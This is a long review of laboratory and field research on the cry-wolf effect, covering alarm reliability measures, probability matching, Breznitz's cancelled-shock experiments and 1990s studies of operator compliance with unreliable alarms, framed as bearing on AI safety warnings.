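# Experiments on alarm reliability and warning compliance, and whether they predict responses to AI safety warnings

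## How alarm reliability and responses to alarms are measured

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to a warning because earlier warnings were false. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1960s, when Shlomo Breznitz began threatening volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelling the threat. Later researchers looked for it among people who work with alarms, in forecasting games, and among residents of areas prone to hurricanes and tornadoes. In experiments that James Bliss and colleagues ran in the 1990s, most people responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true.

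If people treat warnings in general this way, they should respond about half the time to a source whose warnings come true half the time. Researchers need evidence to establish whether people do this, and whether the same rule would hold for warnings about artificial intelligence, such as published tests in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Answering either question requires measuring how often warnings are right and what people do when they hear them, and specialists have made mistakes with both measures.

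### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell signals from noise, sorts cases into four outcomes. When there is danger, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no danger, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. A detector's hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set it off, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do. Engineers usually can't raise the hit rate without also raising the false alarm rate, unless they build a better detector. For example, a smoke alarm set to react to thinner smoke will detect more fires, but it will also go off more often when someone burns toast.

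Someone who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is that the danger is real. This is alarm reliability, or positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

With hit rate H, false alarm rate F and base rate b, the same quantity is

PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The base rate is how often the dangerous event occurs, whether or not there is an alarm. It depends on the surroundings, so improving the detector does not change it.

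*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) used a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. If 1,000 containers go past and 53 are faulty, the alarm goes off for about 42 of the faulty containers (80%) and about 379 of the 947 good ones (40%). Only about 42 of the 421 alarms are therefore true, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true) of 0.10.

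Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV in their experiments by changing only the base rate. Every row below describes the same detector. The last column gives the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct.

| Base rate of faults | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

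An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by H/F, which is 2 for this system. If the odds are 53 to 947 before an alarm, they are 106 to 947 after it, which is still only about a one in ten chance of danger.

A much better detector can also have a low PPV when the danger is rarer. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) describes a hypothetical air-cargo screener with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The screener flags 90 of those and 500 harmless items, so its PPV is 0.15. Raising the PPV to even 0.5 with the same hit rate would require cutting the false alarm rate to 0.9%. A system can therefore do well on hit rate and false alarm rate, which Cazares calls the developer's view, but still frustrate operators because it does poorly on PPV or NPV, which Cazares calls the operator's view.

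Operators sometimes switch off alarms that exasperate them. Cazares cites a US warship off Bahrain in 1987, where somebody had silenced the radar's audible alarm because its frequent beeps were annoying. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed its alert of an incoming Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. The incident is weaker evidence for the cry-wolf effect than it looks, because a person may silence an annoying alarm without having judged how often it is right.

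Cazares proposes sending the 590 flagged items through a second, more expensive screener with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 0.04. The second machine flags 108 items, 88 of them correctly, which raises the PPV to 0.81. Most of that gain comes from the higher base rate, which is 15% among the flagged items compared with about 1% among all the cargo. A second screener no better than the first would have raised the PPV to 0.76, provided the two machines made their mistakes independently. A low PPV is therefore poor evidence that a detector is bad, because even a competent source of warnings will often be wrong when it warns of a rare danger.

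### False alarm rate and false alarm ratio

The false alarm *rate* and the false alarm *ratio* are often confused, but their values can differ greatly. The rate is the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, while the ratio is the share of alarms that are false, or 1 − PPV. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) computes the ratio by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of forecast events. For the containers above, the rate is 0.40 and the ratio is 0.90. For the air cargo, the rate is 0.05 and the ratio is 0.85.

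Meteorologists have confused the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio in print. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on the accuracy of US weather warnings, gave the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but that figure is the ratio, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. A *Corrigendum* (2009) corrected the term and reported that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 had also used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It suggested calling the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm". Cazares, writing for defence officials, instead uses "probability of false alarm" for the rate, and "false alarm rate" for a third quantity, the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance.

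The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, can be calculated from only the alarms that were given. The false alarm rate also requires a count of correct rejections, the harmless cases that raised no alarm. A tester can count these for a cargo screener, which handles separate items, but not for a detector that sweeps a road for mines, because the road has no distinct set of non-mines to count. Most warnings that people give one another present the same problem, since nobody records the occasions on which a scientist or an agency looked at the evidence and saw no reason to warn.

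In the technical sense, a forecaster's hit rate is the share of real disasters that the forecaster warned of, so a forecaster who predicts a crash every year will have a perfect one. In conversation, people usually use "hit rate" to mean the share of someone's past warnings that came true. An audience seldom knows that share, so its response can depend instead on the source's track record, which is the share of past warnings that the audience *believes* came true.

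### Compliance and reliance

Measuring responses to alarms requires distinguishing two ways of depending on a warning system, which Joachim Meyer (2004) called compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is taking the protective action when a warning is given. Reliance is taking no action as long as no warning is given. A hotel guest who leaves the building when the fire alarm goes off is complying, and one who sleeps soundly because the alarm is quiet is relying on it.

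An operator who weighs the odds should base compliance on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. In the container example, the operator has little reason to trust an alarm (PPV 0.10) and strong reason to trust silence (NPV 0.98). False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and missed events should weaken reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments that support this separation and others in which false alarms also weakened reliance. The cry-wolf effect is a claim about compliance, but a study that records only general "trust" in a system may not separate compliance from reliance.

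Researchers usually measure compliance as the share of alarms a person acts on or the time the person takes to act. If operators can cross-check an alarm against other information before deciding, experimenters have to record that choice separately, because cross-checking is neither complying with the alarm nor ignoring it.

In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students tried to detect a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator whose validity differed between groups. They adjusted partly to the indicator's validity but kept responding to non-valid warnings throughout the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging.

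### Probability matching

When people respond to an alarm at a rate equal to its reliability, they are probability matching, a pattern first studied outside alarm research. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) describes a classic task in which a person guesses which of two coloured lights will come on next. Green comes on 70% of the time and blue 30%, in random order. Someone who always guesses green, a strategy psychologists call maximising, is right 70% of the time. Many people instead match probabilities, guessing green on about 70% of trials and blue on about 30%. They correctly guess green on 49% of trials (0.7 × 0.7) and blue on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they are right about 58% of the time.

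If the likelier outcome has probability p, matching is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². Maximising is right with probability p, which is higher by (1 − p)(2p − 1) for any p between one half and one.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms. If the PPV is 0.7, an operator who matches it by answering a random 70% of alarms is right 58% of the time, while one who answers every alarm is right 70% of the time. If the PPV is 0.1, answering a random 10% is right 82% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 90% of the time. Alarm researchers call answering all alarms or none "extreme responding". These percentages weight needless responses and ignored dangers equally. When ignoring a real danger does far more harm than responding needlessly, the response threshold (the probability of danger above which responding is worth it) drops, and answering every alarm can be the best policy even at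 a PPV of 0.1.

How many people match is less certain than textbook accounts suggest. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 Americans, includes a hypothetical game with ten cards, seven marked "1" and three marked "2". Respondents predicted the top card after each of ten shuffles. Only 36% chose "1" every time, and in a similar problem with dice only 30% always chose the likelier colour. These shares barely changed on a retest. But the people who didn't maximise may not all have matched, since they could have mixed their predictions in many other proportions.

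Group averages also hide this. If half a group always guesses green and the other half guesses at random, the group picks green 75% of the time, which looks like near-matching even though nobody is matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) therefore classified each person separately. By the end of 480 paid trials with two shapes, one of which won 70% of the time, 13 of 39 people were maximising and 11 were matching. Another 8 fell in between, and most of the rest chose more or less at random.

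Researchers still dispute why people match. The most influential explanation is that people are looking for patterns, because random sequences are uncommon in ordinary life, and so they keep testing guesses about a hidden order. Some good evidence supports this. People who match more closely in a random sequence tend to do better when the sequence does contain a pattern, and people are more likely to maximise once experimenters tell them it is random. When Saldana and colleagues added a third shape, which makes patterns harder to look for, 26 of 39 people maximised. Guinea baboons maximised with both two and three shapes, as long as they lost their food when they chose wrongly.

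The psychologists Derek Koehler and Greta James objected that a person could maximise while looking for the pattern and lose nothing. *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations* (DiBerardino and Anderson, 2025) reports that in one of Koehler and James's experiments, letting people watch the draws and look for patterns did not change how much they matched. Koehler and James favoured expectation matching, in which a person who knows that about seven outcomes in ten will be green guesses green seven times in ten because those guesses look like the expected result, without considering whether another policy would win more. In their studies, people maximised more often once someone had pointed out the option, and even those who had matched could afterwards recognise maximising as the better strategy.

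Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* that this evidence comes mostly from tasks without feedback after each guess. They fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults who did get feedback. They estimated that 85% of participants searched for patterns, but that the search reduced performance by only 6%. Exploration, meaning trying the other option to see what happens, reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by 13%. These figures depend on the model, but they suggest that pattern search can be widespread without being the main cause of the poor results.

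A response rate that matches the PPV is weak evidence that people keep a tally of past warnings, because reacting only to the last outcome produces the same rate. In the two-light game, a player who repeats a winning guess and switches after a losing one always guesses the light that came on last. If green comes on 70% of the time, about 70% of the player's guesses will be green, even if the player has no idea of the percentage. Likewise, an operator who answers an alarm only if the previous one was true will answer a share equal to the PPV. The difference matters because one true alarm restores the response of someone who copies the last outcome but hardly changes that of someone who has counted a hundred alarms.

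Matching can even be sensible when people compete. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) models many searchers who receive the same unreliable signal about where to look. In equilibrium, they follow it with a probability equal to its reliability. If everyone followed the signal, a searcher who ignored it would have no rivals when it was wrong. This gives searchers a reason to ignore the signal sometimes, which a lone operator facing an alarm lacks.

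Most of these tasks offer a prize for a correct guess, whereas a warning concerns a harm to avoid. DiBerardino and Anderson tested both situations with a computer game of hide-and-seek that displayed the probability that the opponent would use each room. Seekers mixed matching with maximising, while hiders mixed always choosing the safest room with the reverse of matching. For example, if the opponent searches one of two rooms 75% of the time, a person using reverse matching hides there 25% of the time. Players could see the probabilities throughout, so their departures from the best strategy did not come from misjudging the odds.

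## Breznitz's experiments with cancelled threats of electric shock, 1967–1984

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist who studied stress, published his first paper on cancelled threats of shock in 1967. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes a long series of experiments and a theory of how warning systems lose credibility.

*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus feature about faulty disaster sirens, describes the book as a foundational text for later research and says its main finding was that every false alarm made people trust the warning system less. Breznitz judged the effects relatively strong and reliable. But summaries like these leave out sample sizes and effect sizes, and later readers get most of the results on cancelled threats only second-hand or in outline. A 1971 study describes the laboratory method in much more detail, but its experimenters never cancelled the threat.

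### The basic procedure

The simplest version of the experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenter attaches a heart-rate sensor and shock electrodes to the participant and takes a reading at rest.
2. The experimenter announces that a strong shock will follow after a stated wait.
3. Before the wait is over, the experimenter cancels the threat, and no shock comes.
4. The experimenter announces a second, similar threat.
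5. The experimenter compares the participant's fear during the second wait with the fear of people who face the threat without an earlier cancellation.

If the people who went through a cancellation are less afraid, the difference is what Breznitz called the false alarm effect.

Breznitz's basic experiment uses one cancelled threat and tests only whether a single false warning weakens the response to the next one. When the second threat comes, the experimenter has made one threat and not carried it out, so a participant who responded strictly in proportion to that record would ignore the new threat. A participant who still feels some fear must be drawing on something else, such as a general belief that experimenters do what they announce. To test whether people scale their responses to the share of warnings that come true, a researcher has to give different people different shares, such as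 a quarter, a half and three quarters.

The main outcome was also fear, not compliance. Breznitz's 1967 paper concerned an "unavoidable frightening event", so participants had no protective action to take or neglect.

### What heart rate shows about fear

*Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (Hess and Breznitz, 1971) describes an experiment with 96 recruits, all strong candidates for pilot training. Each recruit sat alone in a soundproof room in front of a clock, with a heart-rate sensor on one thumb and shock electrodes on the back of the same hand. After two minutes of rest, the experimenters told them over an intercom that they would get a strong electric shock exactly six minutes after a starting signal. The shock was about 100 volts and lasted about a thousandth of a second.

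Half of the recruits only watched the clock. Their average heart rate followed the U-shaped curve that Breznitz had reported in the 1960s. It was high when they heard the threat, fell as they waited, and rose again as the shock approached. Researchers had found this pattern only when people had nothing to do but wait.

The other 48 recruits also took a test in which they searched a page of random numbers for a particular number. They believed the test counted towards their selection as pilots, which made it stressful. It began in the fourth minute and ended 30 seconds before the shock. Hess and Breznitz compared each recruit's heart rate at five and a half minutes with that in the last ten seconds.

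| Group | Heart sped up | Heart slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the shock only | 36 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Also took the test | 8 of 48 | 40 of 48 |

In the last ten seconds, 31 of the 47 recruits who had only waited had heart rates above the overall median, compared with 14 of the 44 who had taken the test. The analysis left out five recruits who were exactly at the median. The change within each recruit is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the two groups starting from the same level.

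Hess and Breznitz were surprised that most people who had just finished a stressful test were calming down even though a certain shock was seconds away. They tentatively suggested that even future dangers look less threatening while a person is relaxing. They also cited an unpublished thesis by Eshel (1970), in which the test ended 60 seconds before the shock. People relaxed at first, but their heart rates rose again before the minute was up.

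Their equipment did not record the time between individual heartbeats, so they could not measure the brief slowing of the heart that other researchers had found in the last two or three seconds before a predictable shock. The equipment also did not allow them to score the reaction to the shock itself.

That slowing makes it hard to use heart rate as a simple measure of fear. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing* (Koppold, 2026) describes the findings on heart rate and threat as mixed. Several studies found that the heart slowed when people expected something unpleasant, while at least one found that it sped up. A lower heart rate before a second threat could therefore mean that the person is calm, or tense and paying close attention.

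Skin conductance, another common measure, rises when people sweat. Researchers can also ask people how afraid they are. These measures don't always agree with heart rate, so the choice of measure can change which warning appears most frightening. *The influence of warning signal timing and cognitive preparation* (1990) reports a shock experiment in which participants had 5, 30, 60 or 180 seconds of warning. Heart rate was highest with 30 seconds of warning, but changes in skin resistance (the inverse of conductance) and participants' ratings of pain and anxiety were greater with 60 and 180 seconds than with the shorter warnings.

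The relation between felt fear and bodily reactions also varies between situations. *Fear Related Psychophysiological Patterns are Situation and Individual Dependent* (2024) compared several statistical models of that relation, and the models that assumed one pattern for all situations or all people did much worse than a model that let the pattern vary by situation. Breznitz was aware of the general difficulty and devoted a chapter of his book to the "three systems" analysis of fear, which treats what people report, how their bodies react and what they do as separate responses that can diverge.

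### Changing the timing and probability of the threat

Breznitz spent the years after 1967 varying the procedure. Much of this work appeared as research reports to the organisations that funded it.

| Year | What Breznitz studied | Where he reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Length of the wait, and a false alarm | *Journal of Experimental Research in Personality* |
| 1972 | Number and pacing of warnings | Ford Foundation report, Jerusalem |
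| 1973 | Early or late cancellation | US Army Research Institute report |
| 1974 | Probability of the threat, and a false alarm | US Army Research Institute report |
| 1974 | Fear and the avoidance of pain | US Army Research Institute report |

The 1973 experiment on early and late cancellation dealt with a choice that many warning agencies face. Forecasters can call off a hurricane warning days ahead or only when the storm turns away at the last moment. Late cancellation might do more damage to credibility, because the source insisted on the danger until the end. But it might also make people feel they had narrowly escaped.

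Because fear follows a U-shaped curve during the wait, comparisons between cancellation times are hard to interpret. People are fairly calm in the middle of the wait and close to peak fear just before the shock is due, so a late cancellation gives them more to be relieved about. If late cancellation produced a larger drop in fear at the second threat, the cause could be a greater loss of credibility or just greater relief.

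The experiments on pacing used a series of warnings instead of a single announcement. In one later experiment, participants went through Warnings A, B and C over three minutes. Many real systems similarly issue a "watch" before a "warning". Earlier warnings are necessarily less reliable than later ones if some threats fade between stages. If half of all A warnings lead to B, half of all B warnings lead to C, and 80% of C warnings end in a shock, the PPV is 0.8 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A. People who take every A warning as a prediction of a shock will count four in five as false alarms, even though the system is working as intended.

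The probability experiment bears on how much a cancellation ought to matter. If the experimenter announces a 50% chance of shock and the participant fully believes it, a cancelled threat is no reason to doubt the next one, since half of such threats should come to nothing. It becomes a reason for doubt when the participant suspects a bluff. If *c* is the participant's confidence that the threats are genuine and *p* is the announced probability of a shock, one cancellation should change that confidence to

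*c*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *cp*)

Suppose a participant is initially 90% confident that the threats are real, and thinks that no shock will ever come if they are a bluff. If the announced probability is 50%, the participant should expect a shock with probability 0.45 before the cancellation and 0.41 after it. If the announced probability is 90%, the figure should fall from 0.81 to 0.43. After one cancellation, the stronger announcement is hardly more frightening than the weaker one. If the experimenter had said the shock was certain, the participant should conclude from the cancellation that either the threat was a bluff or the experimenter had changed the plan.

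This calculation describes belief, and fear may not follow belief closely. UC Davis' *How Uncertainty Builds Anxiety* describes a study by researchers at the university that compared a shock that could come at any moment with one that could come only at the end of a countdown. The overall probability of a shock was the same in both. According to PsyPost's *Scientists prove Alfred Hitchcock right*, participants were more anxious when the shock could come at any moment, and more likely to opt out of that version. Their anxiety depended more on the risk at each instant than on the total risk. Two groups in a cancellation experiment could therefore differ in fear even if they believe equally strongly that a shock will come.

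### When participants could protect themselves

Later experiments came closer to measuring compliance because participants could protect themselves from the shock. Breznitz let them act at any time from the start of Warning A until well into Warning C, as long as they acted before the shock. They had three minutes, but most of those who protected themselves did so immediately after Warning A began.

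Such early action makes fear harder to measure. Someone who takes protection in the first few seconds has less reason to be afraid for the rest of the wait, so a low heart rate during Warning C could mean either that the person took the threat very seriously or that they dismissed it. Averaging across both kinds of people would hide the difference, so each recording has to be matched to the moment at which that person decided.

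Breznitz thought the exact timing of the decision might explain the relation between fear and protective behaviour. In his next experiment he therefore put people under time pressure, using instructions to control how long they had to decide. He wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behaviour. That aim suggests that fear and behaviour had tended to change together when participants could choose when to decide, though it does not show how closely.

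Outside the laboratory, people can still fear an alarm after they stop acting on it. In July 2020 a siren in Carnation, Washington, wrongly announced that a dam upstream had failed, and seven more false alarms followed over four years. Collienne Becker, a resident, told Nautilus that another alarm would probably still give her a "rush of panic", but that she would wait to find out whether it was real before doing anything. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody was joining him. Becker also began leaving town on Wednesdays to avoid the routine siren test, because the sound brought back the first alarm. A heart-rate monitor would probably have recorded a lot of fear in Becker, but a study that measured only fear would have missed that she no longer trusted the siren enough to evacuate. This is only one person's account.

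Breznitz also distinguished protective behaviour from avoidance, and noted that many real situations give people no good way to check whether the danger was real. A participant who is perfectly shielded from a shock, for example, feels nothing whether or not the shock came. So people who always act on warnings may learn less about a system's reliability than people who ignore them.

The remaining experiments in the book examined whether explaining a false alarm could restore credibility, how training affected performance under threat, and how personality affected responses. Breznitz deliberately left personality until late because he accepted the stress researcher Richard Lazarus's argument that individual differences matter less in very stressful situations. He used strong threats so that the general effects would stand out. This was a reasonable way to find out whether the false alarm effect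 exists, but it means that the size of the effect under threat of a painful shock is a poor guide to milder or more distant warnings, where people probably differ more.

### How a warning system loses credibility

Breznitz's theory starts from the fact that a technically excellent detector can still fail to protect anybody. People act on a warning only if they believe it, and their belief depends partly on what happened after earlier warnings. Each false alarm reduces the credibility of the next warning, which then causes less fear and less protective action, even if the danger is as great as before.

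Part of the explanation concerns embarrassment. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, attributes to Breznitz the idea that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish and think they have lost face, because their preparations now look like a waste. On this account, a false alarm both lowers people's estimate of reliability and teaches them that believing a warning can be embarrassing, and the lesson should be stronger for those who prepared the most. Participants in the basic shock experiment could not prepare, so they could regret only having been afraid.

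People who only keep count of false alarms should react the same way whether or not an alarm caused them trouble, but people who hate feeling foolish should react more strongly when it did, and perhaps more strongly still if others were watching. Participants in a soundproof room had no neighbours to laugh at them, so the laboratory probably left out much of the embarrassment.

Mackie also says that the public responds differently to one false alarm than to repeated ones, and that a single false alarm usually will not weaken the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. If so, the drop in fear after one cancelled shock may not carry over to public warnings when the false alarm is explained. People can also react to the same false alarm in opposite ways. In January 2018, Hawaii's residents received an official alert of an incoming ballistic missile, and a second message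 corrected it 38 minutes later. In a follow-up survey described by Nautilus, at least one respondent said they would never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next missile alert.

### Naive and cynical dangers

Breznitz divided dangers into "naive" ones, such as storms, which occur regardless of the people in their way, and "cynical" ones, which come from an opponent who can notice how people respond to warnings and exploit it.

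Breznitz described false alarms as offensive weapons because the victim's loss of trust can make an attack more likely as well as more damaging. A burglar, for example, can set off a shop's alarm on several nights in a row and break in once the owner has stopped coming to check. If a town ignores a hurricane warning because the last two were false, it will suffer more if the hurricane arrives, but the hurricane is no more likely. Breznitz nevertheless thought that false alarms increased the power of surprise whether or not anyone had caused them on purpose.

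The distinction also affects the best response to a poor track record. With a naive danger, an observer can estimate the reliability of the next alarm from the share of past alarms that were true, as long as conditions stay the same. With a cynical danger, the opponent can manipulate that share. A long run of false alarms might mean that the detector is bad, or that somebody is preparing an attack. If an attack is coming, responding to 10% of alarms because 10% have been true would leave the observer vulnerable, as the opponent intended.

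The shock experiments do not fit neatly into either category. The experimenter controlled the danger, issued the warning and cancelled it. A participant who became less afraid might have come to trust the warning less, or might have concluded that the experimenter was unwilling to hurt anyone. Residents who hear a storm warning have no reason to draw the second conclusion, because the forecaster does not control the storm.

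### Other explanations for the drop in fear

A second threat might frighten people less because warnings have lost credibility, but also because people are still relieved that the first threat ended. In Hess and Breznitz's study, recruits became calmer after a stressful test ended, even though they had had no false alarm and the shock was certain to come. Cancelling a threat also ends a stress, so leftover relief could explain some of the reduction in fear if the second threat follows quickly. Eshel's result suggests that this relief can fade within a minute, so a longer gap between the cancellation and the second threat should help to remove it.

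People may also react less to a second threat because they have got used to being threatened. In a cancellation experiment, they already know the room, the equipment and the wording, while the comparison group may be encountering them for the first time. Adding a group whose first threat ended in a real shock would help separate familiarity from distrust, since its members would know the procedure equally well but have no reason to doubt the experimenter. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who have felt the shock know how much it hurts.

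However, fear doesn't always decline when a threat isn't carried out. The psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed in 1968 that fear can "incubate", or grow, after a danger signal that isn't followed by harm. Stone and Borkovec, in *The paradoxical effect of brief CS exposure on analogue phobic subjects*, cite several studies in which repeated or prolonged exposure to pictures, descriptions or thoughts of a feared thing unexpectedly increased bodily reactions. If fear can either decline or incubate, a cancelled threat could make some people less afraid and others more afraid, and the average effect would depend on who took part and how long they waited.

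The 1971 recruits, at least, were young candidates for pilot training who believed that the experimenters were testing how they behaved under stress, so they had a strong reason to stay composed. The experimenters had split them into two halves at random, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between the halves, but it limits how far the heart rate results apply to the general public.

No independent group seems to have tried to replicate the cancelled-shock procedure directly. Researchers in neighbouring fields cited Breznitz for the idea and name of the cry-wolf effect but did not treat the effect as settled. Nine years after Breznitz's book, one goal of Bliss's *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993) was still "to substantiate the existence of the cry-wolf effect". Very little research had directly studied how false alarms affect hurricane evacuation, according to the University of Delaware's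 announcement of a talk on the subject, *July 1, 1998 Special Presentation* (1998). The psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn described their own result as the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). All three lines of research examined what people did after a warning, which Breznitz's basic procedure could not measure.

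## Alarm reliability and probability matching in the 1990s

Breznitz's basic experiment measured fear in people who could only wait for a shock. In the 1990s, researchers interested in pilots and plant operators instead gave each participant a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, varying the share of alarms that were true. They recorded whether the participant left the task to deal with an alarm and how long that took.

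### Leaving one task to answer another

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) describes a later experiment that shows how the design works. Thirty students each did a tracking task and a pump-management task on one screen. A second screen, at a right angle to the first, showed alarms about two simulated engines. To respond, a student had to turn away from the main tasks, press the space bar and read the engines' oil temperature and pressure. The student then either reset the system or cancelled and went back to the first screen.

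Unlike in the shock experiments, answering a warning in this design takes attention away from the main task, whether or not the warning is true. A participant can therefore think that something may be wrong and still ignore the alarm because the interruption isn't worth it. The design also removes most of the fear, since a student who ignores a failing engine only loses points. The alarm researchers accepted this weaker threat in order to study a behaviour they could count.

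### Bliss's experiment with 138 students

For the 1993 dissertation, Bliss tested 138 students at the University of Central Florida. They alternated between two main tasks from the Automated Performance Test System battery while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and their urgency was low, medium or high. The experiment had three blocks, followed by a questionnaire that Bliss used to check whether students' backgrounds and opinions were related to their responses to the alarms.

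The published version is Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. It covers two blocks of a demanding task that tested coordination of thought and movement. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red visual signal with a low-, medium- or high-urgency sound from a civilian aircraft cockpit. The paper reports the same number of students, the same three alarm reliabilities and the same main result as the dissertation. The two works almost certainly describe the same students, so they count as one piece of evidence.

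About 90% of the 138 students (roughly 124) matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. About 10% (roughly 14) answered all the alarms or none.

Exact matching would have had serious consequences in a real control room. The table shows the outcomes per 100 alarms if an operator matches exactly and cannot tell true alarms from false ones.

| Alarm reliability | Alarms answered | True alarms answered | False alarms answered | True alarms ignored |
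|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 75 | 56 | 19 | 19 |

At 25% reliability, the operator ignores three-quarters of the real problems the system detects. The last two columns are equal because, with matching, needless responses and ignored dangers each make up *r*(1 − *r*) of all alarms, where *r* is the reliability. This balance makes little sense in a cockpit, where ignoring a failing engine is usually much worse than checking a healthy one.

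Bliss found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had statistically significant but modest effects on how often, how quickly and how accurately students responded. Other research suggests that designers can't make up for poor reliability by making an alarm look or sound more urgent. According to Bustamante and Bliss, a 1999 study by Burt and colleagues found that the effect of an alarm's positive predictive value (the proportion of its alarms that are true) overshadowed any effect of its perceived urgency.

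### Who counted as matching

The 90% figure depends on how researchers separate matching from extreme responding. Manzey and colleagues describe the extreme responders in the 1995 paper as those who answered every alarm in the 75% condition or none in the 25% condition. The 50% condition doesn't show which strategy is better, at least when both kinds of error are equally bad. If half the alarms are true and they all look alike, an operator will be right half the time no matter how many the operator answers.

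The two groups also add up to the whole sample, which leaves nobody in between. But a student who answered 45% of alarms when only 25% were true would be neither an extreme responder nor a close match, and Saldana and colleagues found several people like this in their guessing game. Manzey and colleagues write more cautiously that most of the 1995 participants used "a sort of" probability matching, in which they ignored more alarms as the PPV fell. That reading is safer because most students adjusted by degrees, but this doesn't establish that 90% of them had response rates close to 25%, 50% and 75%.

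Bliss and colleagues describe students as matching the "expected probability" of true alarms. People can form this expectation from a figure the experimenter announces or from their own experience of earlier alarms. In the 2005 experiment, for example, Bustamante and Bliss told students the reliability of each system before they used it, so the students did not need to work it out. People have to keep some kind of track record only when they rely on experience. This difference matters for public warnings because few sources announce how often they have been right.

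The share of extreme responders also varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review in which Bliss compared several of his own studies, all with PPVs between 0.50 and 0.75. Extreme responders made up 0 to 12% of participants who could cross-check an alarm against other information, but as many as 52% of those who couldn't. The 10% in the original experiment is therefore not a fixed proportion of naturally decisive people, since many more operators settle on a single policy when they have nothing to help them tell one alarm from another.

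### How quickly people respond

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, reported a preliminary experiment on how quickly people respond to warnings. Their participants also had a background tracking task. Bonuses and penalties depended on both how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to warnings, so they had to decide how urgently to interrupt their tracking.

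Responses were fast when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. Manzey and colleagues report that immediate responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and slow ones at 0.25, the lowest value in the experiment. At middle-to-low values, response times were bimodal, clustering around a short time and a long time. An average would be misleading. If half of all responses took one second and the other half took nine, the average would be five seconds, although no response took five seconds.

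Getty and colleagues concluded that the participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. A simple model shows why a sudden switch can be optimal. Suppose a slow response to a real danger costs *M* points, and a quick response to a false alarm costs *F* points because tracking suffers. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, responding quickly is better on average when

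*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

The response threshold is therefore *F*/(*F* + *M*). The best policy changes somewhere between 0.25 and 0.39 only if *M* is between about 1.6 and 3 times *F*. With a heavier penalty for slowness, the same people should have responded quickly at 0.25 as well, so 0.39 is specific to this experiment, not a general limit on how many false alarms people will tolerate.

On this account, the slow responses at 0.25 reliability were a cry-wolf effect but not a mistake. Three in four warnings were false, so participants had good reason to finish what they were doing first. Probability matching is harder to defend, for the same reason as in the two-light game.

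### A step in speed and a gradient in frequency

The two 1995 experiments produced different response patterns, which lead to different predictions about what happens when a warning system gets worse. Reviews often cite the experiments together, however, as evidence that people respond less to unreliable alarms.

Suppose a system's PPV falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Someone who matches will answer 50% of alarms instead of 75%, while someone like Getty's participants will respond about as quickly as before. If the PPV instead falls from 0.39 to 0.25, the matcher's response rate drops by only 14 percentage points, but Getty's participants go from mostly quick to mostly slow responses.

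If compliance follows a gradient, each false alarm reduces it slightly and each improvement in reliability restores some of it, whereas if it changes in a step, reliability can decline a long way before anyone notices a problem. A researcher who compared only PPVs of 0.5 and 0.9 in Getty's experiment might have concluded that false alarms had little effect on speed.

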